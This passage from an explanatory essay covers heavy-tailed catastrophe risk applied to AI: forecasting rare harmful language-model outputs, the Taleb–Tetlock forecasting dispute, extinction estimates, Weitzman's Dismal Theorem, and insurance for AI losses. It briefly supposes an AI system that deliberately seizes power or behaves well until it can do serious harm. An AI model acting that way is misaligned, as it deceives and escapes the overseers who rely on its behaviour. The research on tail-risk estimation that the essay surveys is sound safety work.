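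The largest events might also be worse than the curve suggests. The physicist Didier Sornette calls such events "dragon kings". *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) describes them as outliers that coexist with a power law but arise from mechanisms that the smaller events do not reveal. *Prediction* (2010) uses earthquakes to explain the contrast. If one power law covers all earthquakes, a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop growing, and nothing distinguishes it in advance. A dragon king belongs to a different population, so it might give some warning.

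Sornette's main example is financial crashes. When each run of losses is measured as a whole instead of day by day, the largest crashes are outliers, which Sornette attributes to self-reinforcing herding and borrowing. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says this approach gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. Those successes are hard to judge without knowing how many warnings were false. Evidence outside finance is mixed. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), researchers still disagree about whether earthquakes include any dragon kings. In *Dragon-kings* (2012), Sornette and Ouillon call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

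However that dispute is settled, a curve fitted to ordinary AI accidents is not a reliable way to estimate the chance that an AI system deliberately seizes power, because the two could have entirely different causes.

### Rare outputs of language models

AI developers can collect far more data than historians of war, because they can run a model as many times as they can afford.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used extreme value theory to forecast failures too rare to appear in a normal test. For each query, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce a particular bad output. This is more informative than a single answer, which would usually look safe whether that probability was one in 1,000 or one in a billion, although the first is a much worse sign.

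The researchers converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test set. The theory suggests that the tail should form a roughly straight line when these scores are plotted against the logarithm of how rare each one is. They fitted this line and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

One experiment used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest of up to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

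Asking a model the same question many times also reveals failures that don't appear in a single answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most likely word at each step, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

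| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On one try, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look similar, but their tails are very different. The 74% includes every request for which at least one of the model's 10,000 answers was harmful, so it does not mean that the model usually gives harmful answers. Another AI model judged the answers, so some classifications may be wrong.

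Both papers' forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test set. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show how badly this assumption can fail. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has about a 99% chance of containing none of them, while ten billion prompts from real users would contain about a hundred. If the model's behavior on ordinary prompts is unrelated to its behavior on this rare kind, no method of extrapolation will help. Schwarzer and Niekum also used Jones and colleagues' method to forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

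One proposed solution is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The method is promising but still needs training data that include the rare kinds of input.

These methods estimate how often a model produces bad outputs, but not how much harm each one causes, which could vary enormously. One harmful answer might repeat information already in a library, while another might help somebody start an epidemic.

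### Taleb and Tetlock on probability and exposure

A dispute between Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock also centres on the difference between how likely an event is and how much harm it does. Tetlock studies forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to future events, and "superforecasters", who do unusually well in them. Taleb and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" when it came to assessing tail risk.

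Taleb's argument rests on the tail expectation, the expected harm from all events above a threshold K. For a loss X with a finite mean,

tail expectation = K·P(X>K) + the integral of P(X>x) from K to infinity.

The first term is the expected harm if every disaster above the threshold only just crossed it, and the integral adds the harm beyond the threshold. For a power law with α above 1, the integral equals K·P(X>K)/(α−1), so the total is K·P(X>K)·α/(α−1). Taleb (2019) derives this ratio in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*.

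Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that kills more than a million people. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10,000 expected deaths. Accounting for how far the toll could exceed a million raises this to 15,000 if the tail exponent α is 3, and to 110,000 if α is 1.1. Limiting deaths to eight billion reduces the 110,000 to about 69,000. With the α of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb found for pandemics, expected deaths are infinite without the limit and about 780,000 with it. A forecaster could therefore get the 1% right and still leave a government badly misinformed about how many deaths to expect.

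Taleb, Richman and colleagues add in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) that small errors in probability can become large errors in size. If planners want to know how large a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and their probabilities are all too low by a factor of two, their answer will be too small by a factor of 2^(1/α), where α is the tail exponent. This factor is 1.26 when α is 3 but about 3 when α is 0.62.

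The claim that being good at predicting the probability gives "no information" about the tail expectation goes too far. If α stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the tail expectation. The claim is stronger when the shape of the tail can change too. If the chance of exceeding a million deaths falls from 1% to 0.5% while α falls from 3 to 1.1, the tail expectation rises from 15,000 to 55,000 deaths, because the disasters become much worse on average even though they are rarer.

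Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments never aimed to measure tails. American intelligence agencies sponsored them to improve analysts' judgments about near-term events, so the organisers chose questions they thought had a 10–90% chance of a yes answer. The winning methods did better than rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. Tetlock and colleagues accept that forecasting distributions of deaths would require different questions and scoring rules.

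Tetlock and colleagues also argue that setting priorities requires probabilities. Governments cannot prepare fully for every threat, and deciding which ones to take seriously involves judging how likely they are, even if nobody writes down a number. In their example, a president whose estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rose from 1% to 10% would have had good reason to act differently. This is a good reply to Taleb's wholesale dismissal of forecasting, but it does not show that anyone can forecast rare events well. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly.

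### Forecasts of AI extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that works with Tetlock, tried to forecast such events in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held before the release of ChatGPT. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but the two groups hardly converged.

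Taleb's objection is much weaker for extinction than for pandemics or wars. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, and its death toll cannot exceed the number of people alive, so the integral drops out of the formula. With eight billion people, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths and a 3% chance means about 240 million, whatever the value of α. Taleb accepts that a single patient's survival is a genuine yes-or-no question, and humanity's survival is the same kind of question.

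The objection still partly applies to the 10% catastrophe, which could kill anywhere from 800 million people to all eight billion. But multiplying the probability by the minimum death toll can understate the expected deaths by at most a factor of ten. The maximum factor would be much larger for a forecast of "an AI disaster" that killed at least 1,000 people.

Tetlock's own doubt about forecasts of rare events is harder to answer. It takes hundreds of comparable questions to tell whether a forecaster who says 1% is more accurate than one who says 0.1%. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction could happen only once and nobody would be left to score them.

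The institute has instead checked the tournament's short-term questions. In 2025 it reported that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to put less weight on the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction, since they may have expected dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they will. It is not strong evidence for the experts' 3%, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

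## Precaution, cost-benefit analysis and insurance under heavy tails

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe even though forecasts of its probability differ widely and nobody can check them. The usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this method can break down when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be.

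### The Dismal Theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. In the standard model, its value is C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

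Suppose the logarithm of future consumption, y, follows a bell curve with an unknown spread. Any finite number of past observations leaves some probability on much larger spreads. Averaging over all of them turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The expected value of the extra unit is then

β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy = ∞

where f is the probability density of y and β is the discount applied to future welfare. As consumption approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity. The density shrinks like a power of |y|, but the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, and exponential growth always wins. For example, let η be 2 and let the density fall in proportion to |y|^(−10). Between a 22,000th of today's consumption and a 485-millionth, the density falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of 485 million.

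Weitzman called this result the Dismal Theorem. Taken literally, it means society should sacrifice almost everything to protect the future, whatever the discount rate. More data make the tail thinner but never remove the infinity.

### Where the infinity comes from

The example also shows that the literal reading is wrong, because nobody could survive on 1/22,000 of today's consumption. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, we should pay even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). In practice, societies accept tiny risks of extinction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

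Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, proposes capping the value of an extra unit of consumption. In a simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1+T) of its former level. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed distribution of warming with a power law whose tail exponent α is 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. The table shows results from Pindyck's formulas with η = 2 and different caps.

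| Loss of consumption at which the value stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 98% | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| No maximum | 13.0 | infinite |

In the first row, the thin tail justifies more spending than the heavy one. The thin tail makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36% chance of exceeding 2°C compared with 23%, and the maximum limits how much the extremes can add. Pindyck is therefore right that a heavy tail does not automatically call for more precaution.

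Nordhaus also doubts that economic disasters have a heavy enough tail to make the expectation infinite. Using declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimates α at about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%, although the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. He says that an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite expectation only if η were at least 4. But his exponents describe the probability of exceeding a given loss, and for such exponents the expectation is infinite when η is at least α. Pindyck considers values of η between 2 and 3 normal. If α is 2.4, the expectation is finite for some of those values and infinite for others, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the tail is heavy enough.

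Another objection is that even if the first unit saved has infinite value, this does not justify unlimited saving. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that the best amount to spend is finite where Weitzman's measure applies. If we could store 5% of today's consumption in a bunker that would survive anything, future consumption could never fall below 5% of today's level, so with η = 2 an extra unit could never be worth more than 400 times its value today.

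This reply depends on the bunker guaranteeing protection from catastrophe. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that climate policy offers no such guarantee, because a catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. If spending only makes a catastrophe less likely, the infinity can return. Millner finds the objections to the utility function much more convincing, but they leave open how society should value a catastrophe.

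Weitzman accepts that the value must have some limit. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), he calls infinity a "side show" and says the real problem is that the answer depends on details nobody can measure. The table supports him, since the thin-tailed results barely change with the maximum, while the heavy-tailed ones rise from 11 to 39.

Weitzman's own way of removing the infinity has the same problem. He sets a minimum level of consumption based on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. If survival is worth 1,000 times annual consumption and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it. If survival is worth 100 times annual consumption, they should give up 33%. Weitzman considers a value of 100 times reasonable for one person's life but probably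 too low for civilisation.

The Dismal Theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust any cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the worst outcomes, or that reports one answer without showing how much that answer depends on them. It does not justify spending everything on safety.

### Applying cost-benefit analysis to AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his 2009 list of possible catastrophes, though he thought climate change was more worrying. The statistical part of his argument fits AI well, since we have never observed machines much more capable than people. The economic part fits less well, because AI could also bring enormous benefits.

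Uncertainty about the spread of outcomes makes both tails heavier. In Weitzman's model, expected future consumption is also infinite, because of the small chance of extreme wealth. The model still favours caution because each gain in wealth adds less welfare as people get richer. With relative risk aversion (η) of 2, unlimited wealth would add only as much welfare as halving consumption would take away. Someone less averse to risk could use the same heavy tails to argue for building AI faster.

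Health benefits are harder to discount in this way, because both the benefits and the risk are measured in lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.075% chance of extinction, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. This threshold is about a fifth of the 0.38% risk that superforecasters estimated in the 2022 tournament, and a fortieth of the AI experts' 3%. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger.

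The economist Charles Jones avoids infinities in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's annual income. Jones also notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death from COVID-19. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is often justified, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

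Such a calculation does not require a heavy tail. If a life is worth 200 years' income, as Weitzman's 2011 figures imply, eliminating a 0.38% risk of extinction is worth about nine months' income per person, and eliminating a 3% risk is worth six years'. The result depends on the probability of extinction and on how much of the risk the money can remove. The reduction in risk may be harder to estimate than the probability, because nobody knows how much safety another billion dollars of research would buy.

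### Ruin and repeated gambles

Averages can also mislead when a risk could end in ruin, a loss such as bankruptcy or extinction that leaves no chance to take further risks. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin has a 99% chance of surviving it once, but only a 37% chance of surviving it 100 times (0.99^100).

Repeated gambles can be bad even when no single loss is ruinous. Suppose a coin toss increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money. The typical player has 52 cents.

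A process like this is non-ergodic, which means that the average across many players differs from what one player experiences over time. The average is useful to a casino with thousands of customers, but not to humanity, which lives through only one sequence of results and has no other copies of itself to share gains with.

Rather than refuse the bet, the player can stake only a quarter of their wealth each time, which gains about 0.6% a round in the typical case. The equivalent for AI would be to limit how much damage any one system can do.

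Non-ergodicity adds nothing if the gamble happens only once. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can account for a single 1% risk of extinction by giving extinction a large enough negative value. The argument about repetition applies to AI if every new generation of models brings a fresh risk. Even then, ruin is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. If the first generation carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with each later generation, the chance of surviving all of them is about 98%.

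Avoiding AI does not remove the risk of ruin, because pandemics and nuclear war remain possible. Suppose these other dangers carry a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, and AI would halve it permanently in exchange for a one-off risk of 1%. After about 20 years, humanity would be more likely to have survived with AI than without it. These numbers are invented, and concern about ruin can support either choice depending on their values. This comparison also assumes that AI must be built now or never. Waiting five years would be better if it reduced the one-off risk by more than 0.25 percentage points.

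### The precautionary principle

*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb et al., 2014) uses the argument about ruin to support a strict rule: nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe. The burden of proof falls on the people proposing the action.

Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system and become irreversible. They leave local harm, including most harm from nuclear power stations, to ordinary risk management. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably. By the same reasoning, a customer-service chatbot would not need proof of safety, but an AI system that could copy itself across the internet might.

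Tetlock and colleagues object that such a rule gives a veto to anyone who can tell a frightening enough story. People have told such stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Supporters of the principle must therefore decide how improbable a story has to be before they can ignore it.

Taleb's side replies that precaution applies only to a precise class of heavy-tailed processes in which harm multiplies through a system. This rules out many frivolous claims, but someone still has to decide which technologies belong in the class, and genetically modified crops show how hard that is. Weitzman, who took heavy tails as seriously as Taleb does, thought these crops were extremely unlikely to cause a disaster. He argued that natural selection had already tested countless genetic combinations, so plants bred for human purposes would probably compete poorly in the wild.

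Tetlock and colleagues also illustrate how many false alarms come with catching nearly every real threat. For forecasters with roughly the skill of superforecasters, catching 50% of real threats means raising false alarms in 16% of harmless cases. Catching 84% means false alarms in 50% of them, and catching 99% means false alarms in 90%. These figures come from an idealised model of events that are not especially rare, so the trade-off for catastrophes could be worse.

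The objection is strong against a general veto, but it does not show that the burden of proof should always fall on critics. Weitzman compares the choice to fire insurance. If one adviser says a house needs full cover and an equally credible one says it needs none, the owner should not toss a coin, because wrongly going without insurance is the much worse mistake. For AI, a sensible compromise is to demand more evidence of safety as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse. Demanding near-certainty of safety would amount to a ban, because that is probably impossible for a general-purpose model.

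### Why diversification fails

Insurance normally works because many independent risks are more predictable together than separately. Pooling ten thin-tailed risks cuts the uncertainty in the average loss by about two-thirds. But if losses are independent and follow a power law with α = 0.8, the typical total loss on ten policies is about 18 times the typical loss on one (10^(1/0.8)). Each policy then needs almost 1.8 times as much capital as it would alone, because a larger pool is more likely to include an enormous loss.

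Insurers can avoid this problem by limiting how much each policy pays. A limit makes the insurer's average loss finite, and diversification works again if the losses are independent. The customer or the victims bear any loss above the limit.

Policy limits help an insurer much less when losses are correlated. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that each have a 1% annual chance of an AI failure, an insurer covering each firm for up to $10 million would hardly ever pay more than $250 million in a year if the failures were independent. If one flaw in a shared model caused failures at all 1,000 firms, the insurer could owe $10 billion at once.

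This is a realistic concern, since most deployments depend on the same three model providers. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning older cyber and liability policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers have therefore collected no premium for it and may not know how much they could owe. Some are now adding exclusions, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at a model provider. That may keep insurers solvent, but it leaves businesses uncovered for the event most likely to hit many of them at once.

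Insurers estimate such losses with catastrophe models, which for hurricanes combine weather records with data on buildings. AI has no comparable record, so modellers must borrow from other fields, as *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* does with warehouse robots. This could work well for routine failures, but if modellers choose the tail of the distribution badly, early AI data will do little to correct it.

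The price of insuring against AI losses can depend heavily on which field is used for comparison. Suppose there is a 1% annual chance of an AI loss above $1 billion, and an insurer covers the part between $1 billion and $100 billion. The expected payout is about $21 million a year if the tail has the exponent that Clauset and Woodard found for deaths from terrorism (1.4), and about $125 million if it has the exponent that Cirillo and Taleb found for pandemic deaths (0.62). We have no data to show which comparison is better, and the 1% is also a guess.

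### Paying for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI coverage worth billions of dollars per company by 2030 if they share data and set common standards. The report's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if this market grows. Other contributors come from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even billions of dollars would be far too little to cover a catastrophe affecting all of society. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe causing $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it led to an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft.

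One of their proposals for these losses is a mutual, an insurer that AI developers would own together. Its members would have a financial reason to monitor each other's safety, and they understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does. But there are only a few leading developers, so a mutual would not spread the risk very far.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would still need to estimate the disaster's probability, and the contract would have to define an AI disaster precisely enough to avoid years of litigation.

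Government backstops can cover larger losses than private insurers can, since a state can borrow and tax after the event. They can also encourage recklessness if companies keep the profits while taxpayers bear the extreme losses. Charging companies for the guarantee would reduce this problem, but the government would then have to price the same uncertain tail risk that an insurer would.

Nuclear power combines several of these methods. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must buy private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total. The Fukushima accident cost well over $100 billion, so this arrangement could leave most of a disaster's costs uncovered. A similar scheme for AI would also have far fewer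 companies contributing to the fund.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who also contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues, has proposed making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, because afterwards the company responsible might be bankrupt or there might be no courts left to hear the case. Under his proposal, courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the uninsurable risk they took.

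Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $10 million. If it also has a 1% chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, $1 billion in punitive damages after that accident would make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe. Courts would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that did not happen, the same problem insurers face. Punitive damages also give no incentive to prevent a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first, such as one caused by an AI system that behaves well until it can do serious harm.
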